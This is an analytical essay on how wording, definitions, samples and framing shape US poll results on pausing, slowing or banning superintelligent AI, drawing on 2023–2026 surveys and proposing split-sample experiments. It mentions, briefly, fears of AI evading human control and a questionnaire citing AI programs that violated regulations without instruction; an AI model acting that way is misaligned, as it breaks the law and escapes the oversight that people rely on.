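Asking about the more capable AI mainly increased permanent opposition. "Never" gained 13 points, while total opposition to building it under current conditions gained only 7, and the bought-in group barely shrank. A majority wanted to hold back even AI that only matches skilled experts. The threshold could matter much more for an outright ban. The first version of the Sanders and Casar bill set its threshold closer to expert-level AI, and only 17% took the "never" position on AI at that level.

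These are net changes, so they understate how many people answered the two questions differently. According to Bryson Gillette, 18% of those who were not bought in on superhuman AI were ambiguous or bought in on expert-level AI. Since 64% of adults were not bought in on superhuman AI, that is between 11% and 12% of all adults. The total not bought in was only 7 points higher for superhuman AI than for expert-level AI, so roughly 4% or 5% of adults must have objected to expert-level AI but not to superhuman AI. A few of them may have had a reason, such as fearing for their jobs while hoping for new cures, but others probably answered carelessly.

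The change was also larger among people who knew more about AI. Opposition rose by 4 points among low scorers on the survey's quiz, by 6 among moderate scorers, and by 11 among high scorers, assuming the 71% in the expert-level table is a misprint for 61%. We would expect this pattern if knowledgeable respondents noticed the difference between the two definitions more clearly, but it depends on that assumption.

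Unfortunately, the survey changed much more than the level of capability:

- *Order.* Respondents read about expert-level AI first. By the time they considered superhuman AI they had already rated the risks of a weaker system, and meeting two levels in turn may have prompted them to be stricter about the second.
- *Autonomy.* The expert-level definition describes "autonomous AI systems that can independently pursue complex goals". The superhuman definition mentions neither autonomy nor goals, which may have made the gap smaller.
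- *Description of the stakes.* Critics warned of "significant risks" from expert-level AI and "extreme risks" from superhuman AI. Proponents, for their part, promised "many" benefits from the first and "enormous" ones from the second.
- *Speed.* Only the superhuman text mentioned a possible transition within months or weeks.
- *Benefits and risks.* Respondents rated different lists for the two kinds of AI.

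The lists of reasons may have had a substantial effect on the answers. For expert-level AI, 83% called curing diseases a good reason to develop it. The nearest item for superhuman AI was ending "disease, aging, and death", which only 58% called a good reason. When an item was the same on both lists, the results were nearly the same too: 60% called competing with other countries a good reason to develop expert-level AI, and 59% said so for superhuman AI. Some respondents may have been less favorable to superhuman AI because the item about disease also mentioned ending aging and death.

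So the 7 points measure the combined effect of two briefings, and the effect of the capability threshold alone could be larger or smaller.

### What people picture without a definition

Leaving the term undefined avoids steering respondents toward one picture, but they then supply their own. The AIMS supplement of 2023 shows how different these can be from the experts' usage. According to Sentience Institute's *AI Policy Insights from the AIMS Survey*, respondents guessed when three kinds of AI would first exist, with no explanation of the terms:

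| Term | Median guess | Already exists | Never |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial general intelligence | 2 years | 34% | 2% |
| Human-level AI | 5 years | 23% | 4% |
| Artificial superintelligence | 5 years | 24% | 3% |

Experts often use "artificial general intelligence" to mean roughly human-level AI, but these respondents expected it three years before human-level AI, which they expected at the same time as superintelligence. About a quarter thought superintelligence already existed in 2023, so a ban would have sounded to them like a ban on something in use.

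People may distinguish the levels better when a pollster defines them. In the 2025 FLI survey, 49% expected expert-level AI within two years, and the same share expected superhuman AI within five years. But these surveys were two years apart, so news about AI in that time may explain the difference instead of the definitions.

Even plain "AI" means different things to different people. The research firm Second Raven, in *What Do People Really Think About AI?*, asked 500 US adults in October 2025 whether AI products and services had more benefits than drawbacks, then had an AI interviewer ask what they had been picturing. Most had pictured tools like ChatGPT, while others had pictured search engines, fitness trackers or something futuristic. Among those who considered only effects on individuals, 62% agreed that the benefits were greater and 10% disagreed. Among the 36% who considered effects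 on society, 31% agreed and 39% disagreed. But people chose for themselves which effects to consider, and those who already distrusted AI may have been more inclined to think about society, so the results don't support Second Raven's conclusion that what people were thinking about entirely determined their answers.

In 2018 the Center for the Governance of AI (GovAI) asked 2,000 Americans whether "AI", "robots" or "AI and robots" required careful management, with each person randomly assigned one of the three terms. On a four-point scale from "totally disagree" to "totally agree", the averages differed by less than a tenth of a point, which could easily be chance. However, 82% of Americans agreed, which left little room for a more frightening word to increase agreement, and careful management is a much milder proposal than a ban.

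In another experiment in that survey, GovAI showed each respondent one of the terms "AI", "automation", "machine learning" or "robotics" and asked which of ten applications used it. The term changed the answers for nine of the ten, including Google Search and driverless cars, so people had different technologies in mind for different words. GovAI also asked everyone about developing AI in general and about developing "high-level machine intelligence" (roughly human-level AI). Average support was 0.24 points lower for high-level machine intelligence on a five-point scale. The FLI contrast seven years later went in the same direction and had the same weakness, which is that the same people answered both questions.

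Questions about conscious AI suggest that near-synonyms might matter more for bans. In the AIMS supplement, 70% supported a global ban on developing "sentience" in AI. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) found that only 31% of the public agreed with government bans on AI with "subjective experience", and 41% disagreed. Philosophers often treat the two terms as equivalent. However, the AIMS figure excludes people with no opinion. Counting only people who took a side in the other survey raises its 31% to 43%, which is still far below 70%. The remaining gap could come from differences in the proposals, answer formats or respondents, as well as from the choice of term.

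*Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) comes closer to testing a change of a single word. It compares agreement with five proposals to protect AIs, which referred to "sentient" AIs in one 2023 AIMS survey and to all AIs in another. Agreement was higher when the wording included "sentient", by amounts that varied a lot between proposals. However, the two wordings were used in separate surveys rather than given to random halves of one sample.

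### An experiment on the definition alone

No published experiment appears to vary the definition of superintelligence while keeping the rest of a ban question the same. In a related design, *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) varied how human-like AI sounded in a briefing packet and asked participants about loss of control, among other subjects, before and after they read it. This tests the effect of the language used to describe AI, but not the effect of defining the AI as more or less capable or dangerous.

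A cheap experiment could measure how the definition affects the answer. Everyone would answer the same question, "Would you support or oppose a law against building this kind of AI?", with the same choices and no list of benefits or risks beforehand. Only the sentence before the question would differ. It would describe AI that either *matches skilled human experts* or *far exceeds the best human experts* at most mental tasks, and one version of each description would add *and could operate beyond human control*. With a sample of 2,000, 500 people would see each of the four versions. Another 500 could see just the word "superintelligence", to show what it suggests by itself.

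After the ban question, the pollster would ask whether people could control such an AI and whether it already exists. Asking earlier would suggest the idea of losing control to every respondent. If the control clause raised support mostly by changing expectations about control, the answers would help show that.

Pooling the versions gives 1,000 people on each side of either comparison. With support near 60%, the margin of error for a difference between the two sides is

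$$1.96\sqrt{0.6\times0.4\times\left(\tfrac{1}{1000}+\tfrac{1}{1000}\right)} \approx 4.3 \text{ points},$$

small enough to detect an effect as large as the 7 points in the FLI survey. It would be harder to find out whether the control clause matters more for expert-level AI, which people may be less likely to fear already. That requires comparing two differences between groups of 500, with a margin of about 8.6 points, and the pollster would need 8,000 respondents to halve it.

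## Slowing, pausing, banning until safe and banning outright

Someone can think that AI is advancing too fast and still not want the government to do anything about it. Others may want developers to slow down, to stop for a while, to stop until they can show that the next system is safe, or never to build it. In the polls of September 2026, support did not fall steadily from the mildest of these measures to the strictest. The highest figure for any measure, 68%, comes from a question that included a permanent ban, while a plain pause got 48%.

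The pollsters asked about different kinds of AI, which probably explains part of the variation in results. How the measures relate to each other also matters, and the difference between a conditional ban and an outright one is less clear than it seems.

### A ban that ends and a ban that does not

A conditional ban has the same effect as an outright ban if the condition for lifting it is never met. How much the two differ in practice therefore depends on whether the condition will be met, which each respondent has to predict for themselves.

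| What a person thinks | Ban until proven safe | Permanent ban |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of safety will come in a few years, and companies should build it then | Support | Oppose |
| Nobody will ever be able to prove that it is safe | Support | Support |
| Nobody should build it, even if it is safe | Support, as better than no ban | Support |
| Companies are careful enough already | Oppose | Oppose |

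A large majority for a ban "until proven safe" doesn't show how long a halt people want. Someone who expects proof of safety in three years and someone who thinks such proof is impossible can both support the ban, and the pollster records the same answer for both.

If everyone answered as in the table, then

$$\text{support for the conditional ban} - \text{support for the outright ban} = \text{share who want it built once it is safe}.$$

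In the 2025 FLI survey, where 30% chose "never", that share was about 34%. The 30% could include both people who would reject even a safe superintelligence and people who think a safe one is impossible. If researchers announced a convincing proof of safety, the two groups would split, although many who had thought safety impossible might dispute the proof instead of giving up their support for a ban.

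Conditions also differ in how hard they are to meet. AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) reports that in the institute's June 2026 survey of 1,007 likely voters, 82% agreed and 8% disagreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate that they can control it. The companies would provide the demonstration, and the statement doesn't specify who would judge it. Control is also a narrower standard than safety. A superintelligence that obeyed its owner perfectly would pass a test of control but could still help that owner seize power, so someone worried about concentrated power might want a stricter condition.

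The pause in the Sanders and Casar bill ends once a new federal department has written rules. The government could do that in a year or two, even if scientists were no closer to agreeing that superintelligence was safe. People who hear "until there are rules" are therefore considering a halt of a very different length from people who hear "until it is safe."

### Six polls in one month

Six pollsters asked Americans about restraining AI in September 2026, or published results on it that month or soon after.

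| Poll | Timing and sample | Target | Measure | Condition for ending it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC | September; US adults | AI in general | None, only a judgement of its pace | None | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |
| Reuters/Ipsos | 17–20 September; 1,277 US adults | AI in general | Slowing development | None reported | 55% a good thing, 13% a bad thing, the rest unsure or no answer |
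| CBS News/YouGov | 16–18 September; 2,051 US adults | AI in general | Slowing development or stopping it completely | None reported | Slowing preferred; "very few" for stopping |
| Politico/Public First | 13–15 September; 2,064 US adults | More advanced AI models | A pause | None reported | 48% pause, 31% continue, 22% don't know |
| Data for Progress | Published 9 September; over 1,300 likely voters | Advanced AI and superintelligence | A pause on the first and a permanent ban on the second | Federal rules for the pause, none for the ban | 68% support, 25% oppose |
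| Bryson Gillette | Late September; 1,000 registered voters | Superintelligent AI | Opposition to companies building it | None reported | 58% oppose |

The first four polls were all of US adults and covered AI in general or its next models. Their results follow the expected order, with support falling from 64% for "too fast" to 55% for slowing down, 48% for a pause and "very few" for stopping completely.

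AP-NORC asked people for their opinion about the speed of AI, without proposing any policy. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, about three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans answered "too fast". People were more united on keeping AI under human control, which eight in ten wanted the government to prioritize, according to Labow (2026) in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*. That goal is compatible with every measure in the table, and also with taking none of them if the companies already have AI under control.

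Reuters and Ipsos asked whether slowing AI down would be a good or bad thing. This question comes closer to a policy, but respondents did not have to decide who would slow it down. Leading AI companies had just called for a slowdown, and The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that 69% of respondents had followed that news. Some of the 55% may have pictured companies agreeing among themselves to slow down, which would require no law.

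Politico's question seems to have offered a direct choice between pausing and continuing. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* quotes Politico's description of the pause as covering "development of more advanced AI models", so people could favor it and still expect to keep their existing chatbots. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) describes the pause more loosely, as pausing AI development to reduce risk. Both accounts give the same percentages.

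A pause got 7 points less support than a slowdown but far more opposition. Only 13% called a slowdown a bad thing, while 31% wanted development to continue rather than pause. Perhaps many people who were unsure about a slowdown clearly objected to a pause. The wording of the answers may also account for some of the difference, because it is easier to choose "continue" than to call caution "bad".

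Questions about how much people worry about AI are a poor measure of which policies they support. In the same Politico poll, 63% of adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, but only 48% chose the pause, so at least 15% of adults saw that risk and didn't choose it. Some of them may have doubted that a pause would help, or thought a moderate risk was worth taking.

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) attributes the lack of support for a complete stop to the benefits people expected, such as medical discoveries, and their wish for the United States to compete. This lack of support doesn't conflict with the 58% who opposed superintelligent AI in Bryson Gillette's poll, because stopping AI completely would presumably end work on existing tools, while superintelligence doesn't exist yet. CBS News' result is also unsurprising given that only 22% of Americans wanted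 to ban new AI research immediately in 2024.

### How much of the difference comes from the measure

Two polls can give different results even when they ask about the same measure, so a gap between them may not be due to the measure. The question about AI's pace gives a rough idea of how large such gaps can be, because several pollsters asked it in 2026 with very similar wording. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63% chose "too quickly" in February, 19% "about the right pace" and 2% "too slowly", while 16% were not sure. In March, Blue Rose Research (2026) found 57% for "too fast". Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports 71% from an Economist/YouGov poll in May, and YouGov (2026) reports 65% from another that began on 29 May.

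Together with AP-NORC's 64%, these results span 14 points. Even the two Economist/YouGov polls, only weeks apart, differ by 6. The September steps from 64% to 55% and from 55% to 48% are each smaller than the 14-point range, so they can't show that support falls with each stricter measure. The drop to "very few" is probably too large to be explained by such variation between polls.

The difference between Politico's 48% and Data for Progress's 68% is 20 points, which is larger than the whole range for the pace question. At least four things changed between those two polls:

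- *Target.* Politico asked about more advanced models, and Data for Progress added superintelligence.
- *Measure.* One question proposed a pause, and the other a pause together with a permanent ban.
- *Sample.* Politico's pollster questioned adults, and Data for Progress questioned likely voters.
- *Format.* Politico's respondents chose between pausing and continuing, while Data for Progress's respondents supported or opposed a bill.

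The same confound affects the whole table. The polls on superintelligence surveyed registered or likely voters, while the polls on AI in general surveyed all adults. If voters were more willing than non-voters to restrict technology, the superintelligence polls would show more support for restrictions even if respondents made no distinction between superintelligence and AI in general.

We can estimate the effect of the sample, at least for the pause. The Blaze gives Politico's results by 2024 presidential vote, and the pause had 58% support among voters on the left and 44% among those on the right. Giving the two groups equal weight, as the close election suggests, produces

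$$\frac{58\% + 44\%}{2} = 51\%,$$

only 3 points above the figure for all adults. On the same assumption, 34% of voters would continue and about 15% don't know. Restricting Politico's sample to voters would therefore explain a small part of the gap with Data for Progress, unless "likely voters" in 2026 differ a lot from people who voted in 2024.

The gap between the two polls appears on both the left and the right. Common Dreams reports that 72% of Democrats and 63% of Republicans supported the bill in the Data for Progress poll. Politico's poll, which grouped respondents by past vote, not quite the same as party, found 58% support for a pause on the left and 44% on the right. The gap could still come from differences in the target, the measure or the format, and the published results cannot separate them.

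Older polls from a single sponsor, the AI Policy Institute, give some reason to think that what a policy targets affects support for it. Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI* reports that 72% of the 1,001 voters YouGov questioned for the institute in the summer of 2023 wanted to slow AI development, and 8% wanted to speed it up. The institute's other 2023 polls found less support for a legally enforced pause on advanced AI research (49%) than for preventing, or perhaps delaying, superintelligence (63%).

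The September 2026 polls show the same pattern, even though prevention is the more drastic measure. Perhaps people give up less when a law covers something that does not exist yet, but differences in wording could also explain the pattern.

### Two measures in one question

As Common Dreams describes it, the Data for Progress question asked voters to support or oppose a temporary pause on advanced AI together with a permanent prohibition on superintelligence. That would make it a double-barrelled question, one that asks about two things but allows only one answer. A voter who liked the pause but disliked the permanent ban had no way to say so.

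The 68% is therefore compatible with very different opinions about the ban. Suppose that anyone who wants at least one half of the package supports the whole. Here are two invented electorates:

| What voters want | Electorate A | Electorate B |
|---|---|---|
| Both the pause and the ban | 25% | 25% |
| Only the pause | 40% | 3% |
| Only the ban | 3% | 40% |
| Neither, or unsure | 32% | 32% |
| **Support for the package** | **68%** | **68%** |
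| **Support for the ban alone** | **28%** | **65%** |

Data for Progress would have reported 68% in both electorates, even though a minority wants a permanent ban on superintelligence in electorate A and almost two-thirds want one in electorate B.

The poll sets neither an upper nor a lower limit on support for the ban alone, because the bill also included a pause. Some people may back a package because they like half of it, while others will reject it because they dislike the other half. An engineer whose job depends on advanced AI, for example, might support banning superintelligence but oppose the bill because of the pause. If enough of the 25% who opposed the bill are like that, support for the ban alone could be above 68%.

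Data for Progress had a good reason to combine the two, since the bill contains both and Congress would vote on it as a whole. The 68% is reasonable evidence of likely voters' reactions to a short description of that bill in early September. It is misleading only when cited as support for banning superintelligence, or for a pause.

A pollster could get both kinds of evidence from one survey by randomly splitting the sample into thirds and asking one group about the pause, one about the ban and one about the package. With 1,300 voters, each group would have about 433 people. The margin of error for a difference between two groups would be around 6.5 points, which is small enough to tell electorate A from electorate B easily.

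### When voters can choose required safeguards

Most of these questions set a restriction against leaving things as they are. The June 2026 survey by the AI Policy Institute shows how much the result depends on that. Voters chose between two approaches to AI regulation, three times over, from descriptions of three policies:

- *No regulation.* AI systems would face no requirements of their own, and responsibility for illegal activity would fall on users.
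- *Guardrails.* Companies would have to build safety and security measures into their most advanced models, including guardrails that stop AI from helping to make bioweapons and from evading human control.
- *A ban.* Building AI more powerful than today's would be illegal "for the time being", until research had proved that the more powerful systems would be safe.

| Choice | All voters | Democrats | Republicans | Independents |
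|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrails or no regulation | 78% to 8% | 82% to 7% | 77% to 9% | 74% to 8% |
| Ban or no regulation | 63% to 17% | 73% to 11% | 56% to 24% | 60% to 17% |
| Guardrails or ban | 66% to 21% | 64% to 26% | 69% to 18% | 66% to 19% |

The description of the ban was practically the same in both of its appearances, but its support was 63% against no regulation and 21% against guardrails. No voter has to change their mind for this to happen. Imagine the policies on a scale of strictness, with no regulation at 0, guardrails at some point $g$ in between, and the ban at 1. Each voter has a preferred level of strictness $x$ and chooses whichever option is nearer. Then a voter chooses

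$$\text{the ban over no regulation if } x > \tfrac{1}{2}, \qquad \text{the ban over guardrails if } x > \tfrac{1+g}{2}.$$

Everyone whose $x$ lies between those two points supports the ban in the first question but not in the second. Their preferred policy is closer to guardrails than to a ban, but the first question did not offer guardrails.

In the institute's survey, at least 63% − 21% = 42% of voters were in this position. They chose the ban over no regulation but did not choose it over guardrails, so the middle option drew away at least two-thirds of the ban's supporters. (The topline doesn't restrict any of these questions to part of the sample, so apparently the same voters answered all three. If random groups answered them instead, the estimate still holds apart from sampling error.)

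The three results also limit how much support each policy could get if voters chose among all three at once. Someone whose favorite is the ban should prefer it in both of its pairings, so the ban could get at most 21%. By the same reasoning, the option of no regulation could get at most 8%. Guardrails would get between 44% and 66%. The lower figure is the smallest possible overlap between the 78% and the 66% who chose guardrails in the two pairings. These limits assume that people answer consistently, which some won't.

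The AI Policy Institute concludes that support for the ban "reads like a refusal of the unregulated alternative more than a call for prohibition". For most of the 63%, this is a fair reading. But the institute never tested a permanent ban. It calls the losing option an "outright ban" in its charts, but correctly describes it as "explicitly temporary" in its text.

It also didn't test a ban on superintelligence, because the proposed ban covered all systems more powerful than existing ones, which would include the next version of an ordinary chatbot. Support of 21% is quite a lot for such a sweeping measure when the alternative is attractive. In the same survey, 82% agreed that companies should not build smarter-than-human AI until they can show that they control it, so at least 48% of voters must have both agreed with that statement and chosen guardrails over the ban. Those answers can be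 consistent, because a person might want ordinary safety rules for next year's models and a prohibition on anything smarter than humans. The Sanders and Casar bill combines rules and a prohibition in a similar way, so a preference for guardrails over this ban is weak evidence about support for that bill.

The poll also describes the guardrails as if they would work. Voters read that the guardrails would prevent AI from evading human control, which many supporters of a ban think nobody knows how to do. For voters who believe the description, guardrails offer the safety of a ban without the prohibition. A fairer alternative might require companies to *try* to prevent loss of control, and the ban would probably do better against it. However, the description of the ban doesn't mention any drawbacks, such as slower medical research, and this omission may have increased support for the ban.

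The institute's parallel questions about local data centers support the idea that a middle option attracts people only if it addresses their objection. When the alternative was data centers with no AI-specific rules, 57% chose to ban them and 21% chose to allow them. When the alternative was data centers whose AI systems had guardrails, 38% chose the ban and 47% chose the regulated option. Support for the ban fell by 19 points, or a third, compared with 42 points in the questions about AI systems.

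The guardrails in the data-center question covered safety, security, transparency, extreme risks and job protections. Common Dreams, citing an Associated Press poll, reports that about 60% of voters wanted limits on new data centers and worried about local water supplies and electricity prices. The guardrails would do nothing about water or electricity, so someone with those worries had little reason to give up the ban.

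The 63% would be the relevant figure if Congress had to choose between a ban and leaving AI unregulated, and the ban would win that comparison even among Republicans. The 21% is more useful when a serious proposal for safety rules is also available. A pollster who publishes only one of the two numbers is assuming which choice the country faces.

### "Ban" and "not allow"

The verb in a poll question can affect the answers even when the measure stays the same. Macmillan's *It Depends How You Ask* describes an experiment, published by Donald Rugg in 1941, with two versions of a question about public speeches against democracy. One version asked whether the United States should *allow* such speeches, and the other whether it should *forbid* them. Far more people said "no" to allowing the speeches than "yes" to forbidding them, although both answers amount to a ban.

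Survey researchers call this the forbid/allow asymmetry. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser repeated Rugg's experiment in the 1970s and found a difference in the same direction. Rugg's explanation was that "forbid" makes the threat to civil liberties more obvious. In *Not Forbidding Isn't Allowing* (1986), Hans-Jürgen Hippler and Norbert Schwarz proposed that people with no strong opinion cause much of the asymmetry, because allowing and forbidding both sound like deliberate acts and these people hesitate to endorse either.

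Their explanation leads to a simple prediction. Let $p$ be the share who definitely want a prohibition, and let $i$ be the share who are indifferent and say "no" to both questions. Then

$$\text{"no" to allowing} = p + i, \qquad \text{"yes" to forbidding} = p,$$

and the gap between the two questions is $i$. If 45% of Americans definitely wanted to prohibit superintelligence and 25% were indifferent (both figures are invented), a pollster would find that 70% would not allow companies to build it but only 45% would ban it. Many people know little about superintelligence, so $i$ could be large. In Politico's poll, 22% chose "don't know" about the pause. Offering that answer would probably reduce the asymmetry, because indifferent people would no longer need to say "no".

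Acquiescence, the tendency to say "yes" whatever the question, works in the opposite direction. It raises support for prohibition when the question is whether to "ban" superintelligence and lowers that support when the question is whether to "allow" it. The asymmetry in Rugg's experiment appeared despite any such tendency, but it might be weaker for AI. The 1941 question was about people's right to speak, and forbidding a company to build a machine may sound like much less of a threat to liberty. "Ban" is also more familiar than "forbid" in arguments about technology, and may sound less severe.

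The prediction is that fewer people will support "banning" superintelligence than will say the government should "not allow" it, though the size of the gap is unknown. The September polls can't test this. In Bryson Gillette's poll, 58% of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI, which is closer to not allowing it. Data for Progress found 68% support for prohibiting it, the reverse of the predicted order, but its question also included a pause and described a bill. A proper test would ask the same question with only the verb changed.

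### Does "until it is safe" inflate support?

Hardly anyone wants companies to build dangerous AI, so a skeptic could object that adding "until it is safe" guarantees a majority for almost any ban, and that we learn very little from that majority. The 82% agreement in the AI Policy Institute's survey makes this objection fairly convincing, because disagreeing with the statement meant accepting that companies could build smarter-than-human AI without first showing that they could control it. Only 8% of voters disagreed.

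The best argument for including the safety condition in a poll question is that it is part of the proposal. A question about the Statement on Superintelligence that left it out would measure support for a law that the signatories did not request. People who want superintelligence as soon as it is safe would count as opponents, even though they agree with the Statement.

This reply justifies asking a conditional question about a conditional proposal, but not using the answer as evidence of support for an outright ban, such as the one in the Sanders and Casar bill. Supporters of the bill would need to ask a question without the condition.

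The objection also overstates how much a safety condition can raise support for a ban. In the institute's forced choices, the ban would have ended once research proved that more powerful systems were safe, but voters still preferred guardrails, which also promised safety, by 45 points.

People may support a ban "until it is safe" without considering how long the wait could be. A pollster could find out by asking supporters two more questions: whether companies should be free to build superintelligence if scientists agreed next year that it was safe, and whether the ban should stay in place if scientists still disagreed in thirty years. Someone who answers "yes" to both wants the conditional ban as written. A "no" to the first question suggests that the person wants an outright ban or a stricter condition, and a "yes" followed by a "no" suggests that they want a delay with a time limit.

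## Arguments and trade-offs stated in the question

Pollsters often put a few sentences before a question about AI, because many respondents have never considered the subject. Someone who has no opinion yet will probably answer using the first reasons that come to mind, which are the ones on the screen. The text may also name supporters of a proposal, so that respondents can judge it by whether they trust those people. Pollsters can also present a drawback, for example by telling supporters of a ban that China might then build superintelligence before the United States.

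A pollster asking about a ban on superintelligence could use any of these forms:

- *No argument.* "Would you support or oppose a law against building superintelligence?"
- *One-sided argument.* The same question after "Hundreds of scientists warn that superintelligence could escape human control."
- *Balanced arguments.* The same question after that warning and a reply, such as "Critics say that a ban would delay new medical treatments."
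- *Forced trade-off.* "Which is more important, keeping AI under human control or getting new medical treatments sooner?"

A question that gives both sides the same number of arguments may still favor one side, because a warning from hundreds of scientists will probably outweigh an objection from unnamed critics. The forced trade-off question measures which of two good things people would give up, assuming they can't have both, and it doesn't mention a law.

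### A six-month pause in three wordings

The best-known experiment on including arguments in a question concerns the six-month pause that FLI's open letter proposed in 2023. On 3 April that year, YouGov (2023) told 20,810 US adults that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed the letter, citing fears of "profound risks to society and humanity", and asked whether they supported a pause on some kinds of AI development. In response, 69% supported a pause and 13% opposed it. The question included the signatories' fears but no objections, so a reader might suspect that the wording produced the majority.

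To find out, YouGov questioned 1,000 adult citizens between 7 and 11 April and randomly assigned each of them one of three wordings:

| Text before the question | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57% | 22% |
| The technology leaders and their fears (the original wording) | 61% | 19% |
| The same, plus critics who said that the letter overstated the risks and threatened research with "enormous" benefits | 60% | 20% |

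YouGov concluded that "question wording seems to have little effect here", but the experiment was too small to support much confidence in that conclusion. YouGov's article does not give the group sizes, but an equal split would put about 333 people in each. With support near 60%, the margin of error for a difference between two groups is then about 7.4 points, and weighting would make it slightly larger. Support was 4 points higher with the one-sided text, which is compatible with a true effect anywhere from about −3 to +11. An effect would have to be nearly 11 points for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Detecting a 4-point effect as reliably would take around 2,350 people per wording, or 7,000 altogether. The result does make a very large effect unlikely, and it gives no sign that the majority for a pause depended on the signatories' arguments.

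Results differed more between YouGov's two polls. The original wording got 69% on 3 April and 61% about a week later, and chance alone would rarely produce an 8-point gap with samples of these sizes. The populations differed slightly (adults, then adult citizens), the news had changed, and other questions came first in the second poll. Any of these could have affected the results more than the wording YouGov deliberately varied.

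On 14 April the think tank Rethink Priorities ran its own version with 2,444 adults from the online platform Prolific. Elsey and Moss (2023), in *US public opinion of AI policy and risk*, estimate that 51% of Americans supported a pause on certain kinds of AI research, 25% opposed it, 20% were neutral and 4% didn't know. They had changed the text so that "some" technology leaders supported the pause and "other technology leaders" disagreed, which gave both sides equal standing. In YouGov's balanced version, more than 1,000 leaders had faced nameless critics. (Elsey and Moss put YouGov's lowest figure at 58%, a point above YouGov's article, probably because of rounding.)

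Rethink Priorities suggests that its more neutral framing may explain the lower support in its poll. The poll also offered a neutral answer, which a fifth of respondents chose, but this can't easily account for the whole difference. A middle option should draw people away from both sides, yet opposition was 5 points higher than in YouGov's balanced version. Among people who took a side, 67% supported the pause in the Rethink Priorities poll and 75% in YouGov's.

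The changed framing is only one possible explanation for the 9-point gap, since two other polls differed by 15 points on nearly the same question. In January 2023, Monmouth University found 55% in favor of a federal agency to regulate AI as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines, and 41% against. Three months later, Elsey and Moss asked a very similar question and estimated 70% in favor and 21% against.

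All of these results concern a six-month halt, without the permanence or prison terms of the Sanders and Casar bill. People may also need less persuading to accept a short delay. An argument that hardly affects support for a pause might affect support for a superintelligence ban more, because respondents could lose the benefits for good.

### The AI Policy Institute's questions on slowing AI

The AI Policy Institute, the think tank behind the 63% for preventing or delaying superintelligence, asked voters in several ways whether AI should slow down. AI Impacts' *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023) lists these beside other pollsters' questions. The institute later repeated one of them word for word in AI Policy Institute's *AIPI Survey*, a poll of 1,053 people on 3 May, probably in 2024. (The institute published its first poll in August 2023, and it weighted this one to the 2020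 election.)

| Pollster | Choice or statement | Slower | Other side |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, 2023 | "Go slowly and deliberately" or speed up, after brief arguments | 82% | 8% |
| AI Policy Institute, 2023 | Slow down AI or develop it more quickly | 72% | 12% |
| AI Policy Institute, 2023 | "It would be a good thing if AI progress was stopped or significantly slowed" | 62% | 26% |
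| AI Policy Institute, 3 May | The same statement | 50% | 33% |
| AI Policy Institute, 3 May | Progress should go slower or faster, with no "don't know" | 83% | 17% |
| Data for Progress, 2023 | A message for slowing or a message against it | 56% | 35% |
| Public First, 2023 | Slow down, accelerate or continue at around the same pace | 33% | 11% |

In the institute's 2023 questions, support for slowing AI development varies by over 20 points. It is highest when the answer option uses favorable wording such as "deliberately", since most people approve of acting deliberately on any subject. It is lowest when the option combines slowing with stopping.

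The second contrast appears within one sample in the May survey. At least 33% of respondents wanted AI to go slower but did not agree that stopping or significantly slowing it would be good. Many of them may have wanted only a modest slowdown, and others had no option to say that the pace was about right. When Public First offered that option, 39% chose it and only a third wanted to slow down.

The effect of the arguments is less clear. AI Policy Institute's *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches* reports 72% for slowing down and 8% for speeding up. Sentience Institute researchers cite that result and add that a more detailed version of the question got 72% and 15%, so the extra detail left support for slowing down unchanged and nearly doubled support for speeding up. AI Impacts' list instead gives 82% to 8% for the version with arguments, which suggests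 that arguments increased support for slowing down. The two accounts may describe different questions. Either way, agreement with an identically worded statement about stopping or slowing AI fell 12 points between 2023 and the May survey, more than the 10-point gap between the 72% and the 82%.

### Policies set against objections in 2026

In its June 2026 survey of likely voters, the AI Policy Institute paired most policies with what it considered the strongest objection to them. It reports that support for federal oversight ranged from 59% to 78% across eight framings, and that oversight always won by at least five to two. The range is a poor measure of framing's effect, because the policies changed along with the wording. For instance, the 78% figure comes from a question that offered voters a choice between guardrails and no regulation, and included no objection to guardrails.

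Four of the eight items are more comparable, since all of them concern a government review of advanced models before release:

| Text or arguments supplied | For review | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Supporters compare AI with other products that affect public safety; opponents warn of red tape, slower innovation and government control | 65% | 19% |
| None, only a choice between required and voluntary review | 65% | 22% |
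| Some leaders want to stay ahead of foreign competitors; some officials fear national security risks | 69% | 19% |
| Some officials warn of red tape; others compare the review to that of new drugs | 68% | 20% |

Support varies by only 4 points across the four versions. That is good evidence that ordinary objections do not overturn a majority for safety review, but it may exaggerate how stable opinion is. The AI Policy Institute's methodology mentions split-sample experiments, but its topline gives group sizes for questions that only some respondents answered and none for these items. The same voters therefore apparently saw all four versions, probably one after another, and someone who has just supported a safety review is likely to support it again.

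Support may also depend on who backs a proposal. In the same survey, 56% of Democrats and 65% of Republicans supported testing when they read that the federal government had been working with AI companies to let government experts test their models. A bill in Congress that would require companies to run safety tests had 72% support in both parties, which was 16 points higher among Democrats and 7 points higher among Republicans. Perhaps Democrats, 86% of whom strongly disapproved of Trump's performance, disliked testing that they associated with his administration. The two proposals differ in other ways, and with about 350 voters in each party, chance could account for some of the difference. Still, a poll that calls a superintelligence ban "the Sanders bill" might find less support among Republicans, some of whom would accept the same ban without his name.

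People can also find an objection convincing without changing their answer. In the summer of 2025, the Program for Public Consultation (2025) at the University of Maryland surveyed 1,202 adults on proposals for regulating AI. Majorities of both parties were receptive to the argument that regulation may harm innovation, but majorities of both still favored all five domestic proposals. However, the questionnaire also gave respondents concrete harms to weigh, such as AI programs that had violated regulations without being instructed to.

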